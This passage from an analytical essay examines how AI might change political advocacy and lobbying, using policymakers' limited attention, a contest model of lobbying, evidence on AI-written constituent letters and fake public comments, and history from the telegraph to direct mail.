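Trust is also slow to build, and people often build it while doing work that AI can do. Former congressional staff generated more than a quarter of the revenue of American lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008, and many had worked for the legislator who became their most valuable contact. If offices use models for the letters and briefings that junior aides now write, they may hire fewer aides, which would give fewer people the chance to earn a senator's trust. People who already have such contacts would gain, but an alignment researcher who moves into governance would start without them.

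## Policymakers' attention as the limit on what analysis can achieve

Officials depend on people they trust partly because they have no time to check everything themselves. If AI makes policy analysis almost free to produce, they will receive much more of it but have no more time to read it. The limit would then be the time of the few people who can act on an analysis. That would help people who can get a meeting with them and hurt people whose job is to write memos.

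### Why information uses up attention

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that an abundance of information makes attention scarce, just as an abundance of rabbits makes lettuce scarce (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Most of what a document uses up is therefore its readers' time. Suppose an advocacy group uses a model to write a briefing for a few cents and emails it to all 100 US senators. If someone in each office spends 20 minutes on it, the briefing takes up about 33 hours of staff time.

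Policymakers were short of attention long before language models. Jones and Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that American policymakers rarely have to search for information, because agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics constantly push it at them. The harder job is deciding what to ignore. A person can think about only a few things at once, and governments have a similar limit. Policymakers busy with taxes may miss a decline in public health. So how bad a problem must get before the government acts depends partly on what else is on the agenda.

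Governments handle many issues in parallel, through committees and agencies that mostly make small changes. But Jones and Baumgartner argue that major changes need the president, Congress or the courts, which turn to any given problem only occasionally. Scholars call the move from many issues at once to a few the "serial shift". *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) is about this shift. A federal law on AI safety would have to compete for this limited attention. A model could quickly draft many versions of the law, but that would not get it considered sooner.

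Getting policymakers' attention isn't enough either. In Washington that is fairly easy, but getting a policy adopted is much harder because the rules require large majorities and agreement between institutions. Some of what looks like a lack of attention is really disagreement, which better access wouldn't resolve.

### How much faster the whole process can get

The effect of a bottleneck on speed is easy to calculate. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

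overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose an amendment takes 100 hours of work, with each step waiting for the one before. Analysts spend 70 hours on research and drafting, and then a senator and her senior aides spend 30 hours reading, arguing and deciding. AI can speed up the analysts' part, so p is 0.7. If it makes that part ten times faster, the speed-up is:

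1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 1 / 0.37 ≈ 2.7

Even infinitely fast analysis would leave the officials' 30 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

The formula assumes that officials do the same 30 hours of work however analysts produce the draft. Faster analysis could increase or reduce those hours.

| Change | Analysts' hours | Officials' hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis ten times faster | 7 | 30 | 2.7 |
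| Analysis instant | 0 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Analysis ten times faster, officials' time halved | 7 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Analysis ten times faster, officials' time doubled | 7 | 60 | 1.5 |

Once analysis is ten times faster, halving the time officials need saves more time than making the analysis instant. If so many competing drafts arrive that officials need 93 hours to deal with them, the process takes as long as it did before AI.

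The formula also leaves out deadlines. Jones and Baumgartner find that governments tend to neglect a problem and then overreact to it. After a serious AI accident, Congress might focus on AI for three weeks. A group that needs six weeks to draft a bill would miss that chance, so analysis fast enough to cut the drafting time to a day would matter far more than the formula implies.

### A test with 32,398 emails

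Letters from constituents have traditionally earned some attention because the effort of writing one shows that the sender cares. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) estimated that about one in seven American adults contacts their member of Congress in a year, and said that even this volume regularly overwhelms staff.

In 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by AI, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, used these as examples to write 100 new letters for each position on each issue. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and AI letters.

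Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, a small but statistically significant difference (Blackwood, 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*). On guns and health care, the reply rates were almost identical. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower for the AI-written emails.

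Some of the AI's letters contained obvious mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Legislators told the researchers afterwards that they looked for missing local details, and a few had districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough to show a letter was fake. Current models make fewer such mistakes, and a campaign with a list of voters could supply real names and street addresses.

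The experiment is weaker evidence about influence, because Kreps and Kriner measured replies, and an aide can send a polite reply without telling the legislator anything. The human letters also came from students at one university, few of whom can have lived in the districts they wrote to. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of letter from outsiders, and it can't show how well an office distinguishes either from its real constituents' mail.

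Still, the results suggest that by 2020 a fluent email was no longer good evidence that a person had written it. McCabe writes in *Arguing with the Machine* that a representative could once respect the effort behind a constituent's rebuttal while disagreeing with it, but that now anyone with a cheap AI subscription can generate 2,500 polished words.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, was about to vote on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but this time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees. Its board rejected the fees 7–5. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick,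 a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that it had not, although the company uses AI elsewhere in its product and in other campaigns. He cited confidentiality and wouldn't explain how the company had generated the emails. The agency's cybersecurity team had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the emails. The agency said that was too few to draw a conclusion.

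The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said they made "a massive difference", but Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* notes that he said so in a sponsored interview, where he had a strong incentive to exaggerate. The board also faced other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and that about 250 people joined the meeting, where many opponents complained about the cost. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board voted to consider more alternatives, so the plan may survive.

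In later cases, too, AI use is suspected but not proven. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had not written the letters about air rules that a campaign sent in their names. The business group behind the campaign denied using AI, though the platform it used, Speak4, advertises AI-written letters. In North Carolina, elected officials checked some messages supporting a gas pipeline and found constituents who had never heard of them, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in Ohio and elsewhere have received a wave of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. The clearest wrong in these cases is the use of people's names without their consent, a practice older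 than language models.

Governments have begun to respond. In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 1159, which prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, said that an AI is not entitled to three minutes at a school board meeting. Under the bill, agencies would also not have to treat messages from bots as though people had sent them.

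The federal government has fixed a cruder problem that did not involve AI. People who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the federal comment website, could state how many people the file represented, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a change to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site stopped asking for this number on 4 September 2026.

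### How officials are likely to adjust

The easiest adjustment is to stop counting letters. Federal agencies can already do this because, as Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, the law on rulemaking does not require them to consider the number of comments. They have to address the arguments, and a large number of comments may contain only a few substantive ones. Elected officials need to know how many voters care, so they would have to find another way to measure it. Kreps and Kriner suggest polls and town meetings. Polls don't require any contact with advocates, but town meetings make human contact more valuable, since someone has to persuade residents to attend.

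Officials may also rely more on people they already know. This response would raise the value of human contact most, but mainly for people who already have it. The donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment got their meetings through an email from a group writing on their behalf. An aide who suspects that a model wrote such an email might delete it and phone a lobbyist she has known for years. Newcomers and constituents who have never met their senator would lose out. Nobody seems to have measured how far this has gone, although *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes planned research on how generative AI changes political communication and behaviour.

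Sorting the mail with AI mostly has the opposite effect. A tool like Consult, the British government's system for tagging consultation responses, reduces 20,000 emails making the same argument to one line on a dashboard. An original argument from an unknown group can get its own line, so the group has less need for a lobbyist to bring the argument to an official's attention.

Software that tries to detect AI writing is more likely to do harm. Kreps and Kriner cite research in which detectors were right close to 90% of the time. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by a model in the names of invented people, and the detector misjudges one letter in ten. It will flag 90 of the fakes and 90 of the 900 genuine letters, so half the letters it flags will be genuine. It would also flag a letter from a real constituent who asked a chatbot for help because she finds English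 difficult.

Checking who sent a letter is a better test than checking how it reads, but it takes time, and the South Coast agency got only five replies. Federal agencies also face a legal risk if they let a model discard comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that former officials warn that courts may overturn actions that involved AI.

### Whether AI can give officials more attention

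The bottleneck would matter less if AI also helped policymakers. A senator with a good AI assistant might learn in ten minutes what used to take her two hours, and the officials' 30 hours in the example would shrink.

Simon proposed a test for such systems. A new one saves an organisation attention only if it absorbs more of the information people used to receive than it produces for them to read. Consult passed this test in the British water review because checking its work took far less time than reading every response would have. A model that wrote the chief of staff a page of commentary on every incoming email would fail.

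Offices could also use AI to answer more letters. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* concludes from two experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. But if a model reads the letter and writes the reply, the senator has given the letter no attention, so the constituent may be happier without having had any more influence.

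AI therefore seems likely to save a lot of time on reading and sorting, and to help the agencies and committees that already work on many issues in parallel. It should help less with major legislation. An assistant can summarise 40 bills, but it can't add days to the Senate's calendar or decide for a senator which bill she should call in favours for. Jones and Baumgartner also argue that people are bad at weighing different kinds of problems against each other, and that emotion largely determines which ones they attend to. A model could compare the risks of AI with the cost of electricity, but a senator whose voters are furious about electricity prices will probably deal with those first.

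A policymaker would save the most time by letting an AI assistant decide what reaches her. A chief of staff does this today, so an AI that did it well would take over some of the work that policymakers' limited attention seemed to protect from automation. She might still want a person who could notice what the AI had left out.

Alignment research has a similar bottleneck, since people still review AI's code and conclusions. A company can hire more reviewers, although people who can judge conceptual arguments are scarce. The number of senators doesn't grow with the amount they have to read. This difference supports premise 2 for the political process as a whole, but it doesn't protect the analysts who supply it. If senators' time is the limit, another memo adds little, whether a person or a model writes it. Someone entering governance might do more good by getting three allied groups to agree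 on one draft, so that a senator's office has two fewer to read.

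## When advocates and their opponents both automate

Even if three allied groups agree on one draft, the developers' lobbyists will oppose it, and they can use the same AI models to do so. Research is different because a training method that makes a model less sycophantic keeps working when a rival laboratory finds another method. A briefing that would have won over an undecided senator may achieve nothing if the other side sends her an equally good one.

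### A contest between 1 and 9

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

chance of winning = own effort / (own effort + rival's effort)

Effort here means effective effort, so someone who gets twice as much done in an hour supplies twice as much effort. Suppose a coalition of safety groups puts in 1 unit and the developers put in 9.

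| Change | Coalition's effort | Developers' effort | Coalition's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Both sides ten times as productive | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Coalition ten times, developers twice | 10 | 18 | 36% |

When both sides become ten times as productive, each side's odds of winning stay the same and officials get ten times as much to read. The coalition's odds improve only if it gains more from AI than the developers do.

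The exact numbers depend on the formula. If each side's effort is squared, for example, so that a lead counts for more, the coalition's chance starts at about 1% and reaches 24% in the third case.

A bill's supporters also have to win more than once. A US federal law must pass both the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, so it is much easier to stop or dilute a bill than to pass one, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out. If these were three independent contests and the coalition had a 36% chance in each, it would win all three less than 5% of the time. The same obstacle has helped to protect state laws such as SB-53. Von Eynern and Schnock's *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* describes two failed attempts by the industry to have Congress override state AI laws, first in the 2025 budget bill and then in the annual defence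 bill.

Alignment research also has a rival, in a sense, because it has to keep up with research that makes models more capable. The same AI agents can speed up both, and Wehner's forecast had capabilities research speeding up first. If what matters is keeping pace, a tool that helps both equally may not improve safety research's odds either. Individual safety results still keep their value, unlike a briefing that an opponent's briefing has cancelled out.

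### When money can buy the work

Until recently, money could buy only some of the work a political campaign needed. A group with a large budget could still struggle to hire someone who understood both frontier models and the state senate. Volunteers were scarce too, because they give their time only to causes they care about. If AI can do the work of these specialists and volunteers, budgets will matter more.

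Suppose people still supply 1 and 9 units, and the coalition also buys AI work worth 10 units. If the developers have twice as much money and buy 20, the coalition's chance rises from 10% to:

11 / (11 + 29) = 27.5%

If the developers have thirty times as much money and buy 300, its chance falls to:

11 / (11 + 309) ≈ 3.4%

The more AI work the two sides buy, the closer each side's chance of winning gets to its share of their combined money. This helps causes with rich donors and few experts, and hurts those with many volunteers and little money.

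AI safety could be either kind of cause. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded Public First, a network that supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Von Eynern and Schnock report him saying that his side had $50 million and 80% of public opinion, while its opponents had $100 million and 15%. On money alone, that is the two-to-one case. Public opinion is a separate advantage that a campaign can't simply buy with AI, although it can spend money trying to change it.

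### Lobbying software since 2023

An early test suggests these tools were limited at first. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, then asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, only about 20 more than if it had always answered no (70.9%). Its predecessor was right in only 52.2%.

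The model also wrote letters to the sponsors of relevant bills. For the drug company Alkermes, it first wrote a letter praising a bill that would require the government to negotiate prescription drug prices. Nay then told it that the company wanted profits and that the letter should hide this motive. The model then wrote a letter requesting that the government consider the costs of researching, making and marketing drugs.

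In a *New York Times* essay that same month, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that, besides writing letters, an AI system could work out which people had the most influence over a policy and then target them. This would automate a lobbyist's strategy as well as the drafting.

Commercial products now automate parts of advocacy. In April 2026 the software company Quorum (2026) launched agents that handle work before and after meetings with lawmakers. In June it released an agent that turns a client's press releases into draft messages to legislators, and in July it launched one that recommends a position on each bill a client is tracking, with a priority and reasons. FiscalNote sells a tool that writes entire bills and amendments. A person still approves each message and position in Quorum's system, and nobody has automated the meetings with lawmakers.

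These descriptions come from vendors, and nobody seems to have tested whether their customers win more often. Most lobbyists probably don't use AI this way yet. Quorum's *The Autonomy Gap* (2026) reports that 53.8% of government affairs professionals use AI, but that most of them just paste a bill into a chatbot and read the summary. Doing that can't have made many of them ten times as productive.

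Quorum's customers include both corporations and advocacy organisations. If both buy the same agents, the result should look more like the second row of the table than the third.

### Meetings in Brussels

The developers' head start is easiest to see in the European Union, which publishes lists of officials' meetings. In *Byte by byte* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held that year. Industry and trade associations had 84, civil society had 12, and academics had one. Google alone had ten. In the European Parliament, industry had 185 of the 277 AI meetings that members registered in 2023, and civil society had about one in ten.

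Newer counts show a similar imbalance, though they cover different events.

| Count | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI, 2023 | 84 of 97 | 12 of 97 |
| Meetings of 13 Commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules, 2025 | 84% | 7.8% |
| Attendance at five workshops on the Digital Omnibus | 114 of 138 | 9 of 138 |

The middle row comes from The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) and covers much more than AI. The last row comes from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) and concerns the package of changes that delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. LobbyControl also cites a fall in NGOs' share of meetings with Commissioners' cabinets, from 22% under the previous Commission to 16% under the current one. Chatbots spread over the same years, so they haven't given civil society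 equal access. But the current Commission came in with a deregulation agenda, which could explain the fall by itself.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaign against corporate influence, so they have a reason to stress these figures, but they rely largely on public records. The number of meetings is also only a rough measure of influence. An official may learn more from one good meeting with a rights group than from five with companies that repeat the same demand.

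The technology industry has also increased its spending on lobbying in Brussels to about €151 million a year, up over 50% from four years earlier, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Big technology companies lobbied on AI more than on any other topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

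### Whether small groups gain more

A company with 50 lobbyists already has someone to read every draft, so an AI model may only speed up that work. In a group with two lobbyists, it may do work that nobody was doing before. This is the best argument for expecting the outcome in the third row of the table, and Nay made a version of it in 2023. He thought cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and ordinary citizens most, but only with some kinds of influence, since campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model writes.

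During the negotiations over the AI Act, Meta did lobbying work that small groups couldn't. It sent EU governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own, with the three institutions' positions in three columns and Meta's preferred wording in a fourth. Meta rewrote dozens of articles and gave reasons for each change. Corporate Europe Observatory said that only an organisation with many full-time lobbyists could produce that much detail. A two-person group with a current model could probably draft something similar in a few days, though it would still need an expert to check the legal wording.

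In the next stage of the process, the EU invited nearly 400 organisations to help write a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that many civil society groups had just one or two people following the entire process, with short deadlines for commenting on each draft. One participant wanted to find allies but had no list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. AI could have helped with both the workload and the search for allies.

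But the developers had workshops with the people running the drafting that other groups could not attend. In the sessions those groups could attend, participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told participants that only minor changes were possible. Faster writing would not have got those groups into the earlier workshops.

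The contest model can include this limit. Suppose half of each side's original effort is written work, which AI speeds up, and half is meetings, which it does not. If AI makes the coalition's written work ten times as productive and the developers' twice as productive, the coalition has 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 units and the developers have 9 + 4.5 = 13.5. The coalition's chance is then 29% instead of 36%. It would be even lower if written work had no effect without a meeting to explain it.

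Large companies may also get more from AI than is assumed in the table. Nay noted that a company could improve a lobbying model by giving it internal data. AI developers can use their newest models before anyone else, which is partly why Vaintrob worried about regulators falling behind. A company can also pay for ten agents to check one another's work when a small group can afford only one.

Nobody seems to have measured whether small groups gain more. A funder could test this by giving lobbying tools and training to a random half of the groups it supports, then comparing how many of each half's proposed amendments appear in later drafts.

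### The 2026 midterms

In the US congressional elections of November 2026, Public First, which favours stricter AI rules, spent about as much as its main opponent, Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, NDTV Profit reports. But Leading the Future had raised $125 million, compared with $80 million for Public First's political committee, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

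However, Public First is not a small civil society group, since half of its committee's money came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. If AI makes money the main source of political effort, the campaign for stricter AI rules could come to depend heavily on an AI company. Meta also set aside $65 million to help elect state officials who favour AI, according to a report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

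Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB-53. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 41 of 48 elected, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays reporting by WIRED. These results don't show how many candidates would have won without the groups' money.

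The most direct fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for the US House. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Under the contest model, he would have had a 65% chance of winning if those sums had been the only effort in the race. He lost, but one race can't refute that estimate, and voters had plenty of other reasons to choose between the candidates.

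The race exposed the model's assumption that effort never hurts the side making it. Leading the Future's first attack on Bores boosted his campaign, as Weigel (2025) described at the time in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The group's part in his eventual defeat mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after objections from OpenAI's employees. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, report that both networks largely stopped backing candidates directly in the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis cited by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

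Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

The midterms provide little evidence about how AI changes the balance between advocates and their opponents, because much of this money bought television time, text messages and direct mail. A model can write an advertisement for almost nothing, but it doesn't lower the price of airtime.

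### What one more advocate achieves

Rivalry gives both sides a reason to keep their staff. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times as productive, and the coalition dismisses half its staff to save money. It then has 5 units of effort against its opponents' 90, and its chance of success falls from 10% to about 5%. In work without a rival, such as tagging consultation responses, an office can use the same productivity gain to employ fewer people.

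Employment figures so far fit this argument. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports an estimated 890 full-time technology lobbyists in Brussels in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that new firms focused on AI have appeared in Washington. New laws and new money probably explain more of the growth than rivalry between AI tools does, and one industry representative told Bloomberg Government that many technology lobbyists had probably just rebranded themselves. Still, AI hasn't led these firms to do without lobbyists.

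But an advocate can keep a job without making a difference in it. Before AI, one more advocate would raise the coalition's effort from 1 to 2 and its chance of winning from 10% to 18%. AI's effect on that gain of 8 percentage points depends on whether it multiplies people's work or replaces it.

| Effect of AI | Without the extra advocate | With the extra advocate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 against 9 | 2 against 9 | 8.2 points |
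| Makes each person ten times as productive | 10 against 90 | 20 against 90 | 8.2 points |
| Adds 10 and 90 units that need no extra people | 11 against 99 | 12 against 99 | 0.8 points |

In the second case, the newcomer uses AI as effectively as everyone else, so adding her is as valuable as before. In the third, AI supplies most of the effort on both sides, so she adds little to a large total. Her group might still employ her, since 0.8 points could be worth a salary when a law is at stake. But someone who chose advocacy over alignment research would give up more research and achieve less through advocacy.

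The starting point also matters, and in the model it favours advocacy. An extra person raises a side's chance by 8.2 points when that side has 1 unit against 9, but by only 2.6 points when it has 9 against 9. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar case from experience, arguing that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI, and that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Its author runs a think tank that does this sort of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

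All these gains depend on the other side not responding. If the developers answered the coalition's second advocate by doubling their effort, the effort would be 2 against 18 and the coalition would be back at 10%. The developers have less reason to respond when a new advocate is talking to a policymaker neither side has reached.

The kind of work matters more than the job title. An advocate who mostly writes briefings is close to the third case, because both sides can use a model to write them. One who persuades an independent group to support the bill is closer to the second. *The current bottleneck* argues that policymakers change their minds after hearing the same message from several independent people. An advocate can use a model to send a message many times, but the copies count as one source to a chief of staff who knows they all came from the same group.

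## How earlier technologies changed political work

The telegraph, the computer and email each made part of political work much cheaper, yet politics still employs many people. Congressional staff gave less weight to copied messages long before language models could write them. A defender of premise 2 could cite this history as a reason to expect governance work to resist AI too.

| Technology | Task it made cheap | Number of workers | Work that gained value |
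|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Sending instructions and reports abroad | Rose, mostly for other reasons | Coding messages, deciding policy in the capital, winning a host's trust |
| Email to Congress | Writing to a legislator | Barely changed in the House | Sorting and answering mail |
| Computerised direct mail | Writing to thousands of chosen supporters | A new profession grew | Choosing lists, writing appeals |
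| Online rulemaking | Commenting on a planned rule | No reliable count | Checking who sent a comment |

### Ambassadors after the telegraph

Before the telegraph, ambassadors often had to make policy themselves because instructions took too long to arrive. Nicholls (2009) writes in *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* that sending a letter from Japan to Britain and getting a reply took over four months. In 1864 the British minister in Japan, Rutherford Alcock, organised an attack on gun batteries that had closed a strait to trade. The foreign secretary had already written to recall him and to warn against using force, but the letters arrived too late.

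By 1875 a telegraph line connected Britain and Japan. Harry Parkes, the British minister in Japan, feared that Russia and Japan would carve up Korea, and he telegraphed London to propose occupying a Korean harbour first. The Foreign Office asked its ministers in Berlin and St Petersburg about this. They had heard nothing to support his fears, and the Foreign Office ordered him to drop the plan.

If officials in London could decide such things, Britain might not have needed a minister in Tokyo. Some people had doubted the value of permanent ambassadors even before the telegraph. In *The Practice of Diplomacy*, Foster (1906) quotes John Adams suggesting in 1783 that the United States might soon recall all its ministers from Europe and send missions only on special occasions. Later critics added that steamships, telegraphs and newspapers would let foreign ministries deal with each other directly.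 In *Review Essay 516*, Spokojny (2023) repeats a story that the British statesman Lord Palmerston supposedly greeted his first diplomatic telegram in the 1860s with "By God, this is the end of diplomacy!" But Foster also quotes Palmerston telling a parliamentary committee about a decade earlier that newspapers and open debate had made diplomats more important.

The number of American diplomats rose from 45 in 1860 to 63 in 1890 and 121 in 1910, according to *A Short History of the Department of State*. The Department's own staff grew faster, from 42 to 76 to 234. This fits the idea that power moved to the capital, but most of the staff growth came after 1898, more than 30 years after the transatlantic cable, and the *Short History* attributes it to the commitments the United States took on after its war with Spain. The telegraph clearly didn't make diplomats unnecessary, but these numbers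 can't show whether it created any jobs for them.

The telegraph changed how diplomats spent their time. *Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003) examines this change through three diplomatic crises. Steury (2004), who reviewed the book for a CIA journal, describes how embassy staff had to encipher every telegram they sent and decipher every one they received, while their governments demanded more reports. A career that had left time for other pursuits became more than a full-time job. Britain's Foreign Office also hired resident clerks in 1859 to handle telegrams.

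Cost slowed diplomats' use of the telegraph. The US secretary of state's first enciphered cable to France, sent in 1866, cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. In July 1914, an American vice-consul general in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent his warning of war by letter. It reached Washington the day before Austria declared war on Serbia.

Historians disagree about how much independence diplomats lost to the telegraph. Nicholls reads Nickles as concluding that the telegraph devastated their independence, though Publishers Weekly's *Under the Wire* (2003) notes that Nickles found exceptions. Daniel Headrick thinks that costs, garbled messages and headstrong officials limited the effect at the edges of empires. Nicholls finds that the effect took about 30 years in Japan. London took little interest in the country and gave Ernest Satow, British minister in Tokyo from 1895,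 few instructions even when he asked for them. Ministers in London took over the policy only when Britain negotiated an alliance with Japan, signed in 1902, and their envoy in Tokyo was left mainly to deliver drafts.

Governments still keep ambassadors, even though leaders can now phone each other. The political scientist David Lindsey, whose work Spokojny describes, explains this by arguing that a host government confides in a diplomat who sympathises with it more than his own government does. Walter Hines Page, the pro-British American ambassador in London during the First World War, heard things that British officials would not have told his president. Lindsey shows that leaders tend to choose sympathetic diplomats, but he can't tell from his statistics whether such diplomats get better results.

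### Four times the mail

Email made it almost free to write to a member of Congress. Roll Call's *E-communications Swamp Hill* (2005) reports a count by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies congressional offices. Congress received about 50 million messages in 1995, almost all by post, and 200.4 million in 2004, only 7.5% by post. The 2004 total averages about 375,000 messages for each of the 535 members, or 1,500 per working day. At a minute per message, reading them would take each office 25 hours of staff time a day.

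The number of staff did not rise to match. Members of the House employed 7,067 personal staff in 1979 and 7,282 in 1997 (Ornstein, Mann and colleagues, *Vital Statistics on Congress*, 2013). Total House staff grew by under 5% between 1977 and 2023, from 8,831 to 9,247 (Petersen, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, 2023). Senate staff grew more, by 22% between 1987 and 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, 2023), but part of that growth was in leadership offices.

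These figures are weak evidence of how much staff Congress needed. The House caps the number of permanent staff a member may hire, so an office with four times the mail can't hire four times the people to answer it. Instead, half of senior managers said in the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* that they had shifted resources to answering constituents within the previous two years, and 73% said their offices were spending more time on it. Most offices still answered at least some of their email with posted letters. Roll Call (2011) reports the Foundation's finding that mail had grown by 200% to 1,000% in a decade while the number of people reading it had hardly changed.

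Staff who specialised in policy fared worse, because of a political decision rather than email. House committees employed 2,147 people in 1993 and 1,266 in 1995, after a new Republican majority cut their staff. This reduction of about 40% was far larger than any change in House staffing that can be traced to computers.

Offices also gave the average message less attention. Junior staff log incoming messages, and LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* reports that staff consider the vast majority of digital correspondence irrelevant to policy decisions. A 2015 study cited in *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* found that 66% of offices compiled a weekly report on their mail and 8% never compiled one. Fox News' *E-Mail Increases Constituent Notes to Lawmakers* reports that in the Foundation's survey of 202 offices,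 a personal message, whether on paper or by email, carried more weight than a mass mailing.

### Letters that paid for themselves

Congress had a fixed number of people to read messages that were cheap to send, while the campaigns sending them could hire as many people as the money raised by the messages would cover.

By the 1960s, commercial brokers were compiling mailing lists from sources such as car licences and magazine subscriptions, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The "Junk Mail" Men* (2019). After Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election, the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie copied out the names of Goldwater's donors and started writing to them. Computers then made it practical to store and sort such lists and print a letter to each person.

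Direct-mail fundraising created skilled jobs because its profits depended on how many people replied. Suppose a letter costs 20 cents to print and post, and the average donor gives $15. If 2% of people reply, 100,000 letters cost $20,000 and raise $30,000. If only 1% reply, they raise $15,000 and the campaign loses $5,000. A consultant who can raise the response rate by picking a better list or writing a better appeal is therefore worth a large fee.

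In Campaigns & Elections' *How the Business of Politics Became a Multi-Billion-Dollar Industry*, one direct-mail consultant recalls that in the 1970s they were still a small group who had to persuade campaigns that mail worked at all. Early political consultants were mostly generalists, but later ones specialised in fundraising, telemarketing, opposition research or managing voter databases. Brookings' *Campaign Warriors* (2016) describes the profession's rapid growth and credits consultants with helping to redefine the role of political parties. Television and polling also created many of the jobs, and nobody seems to have counted consultants as carefully as Congress counts its staff.

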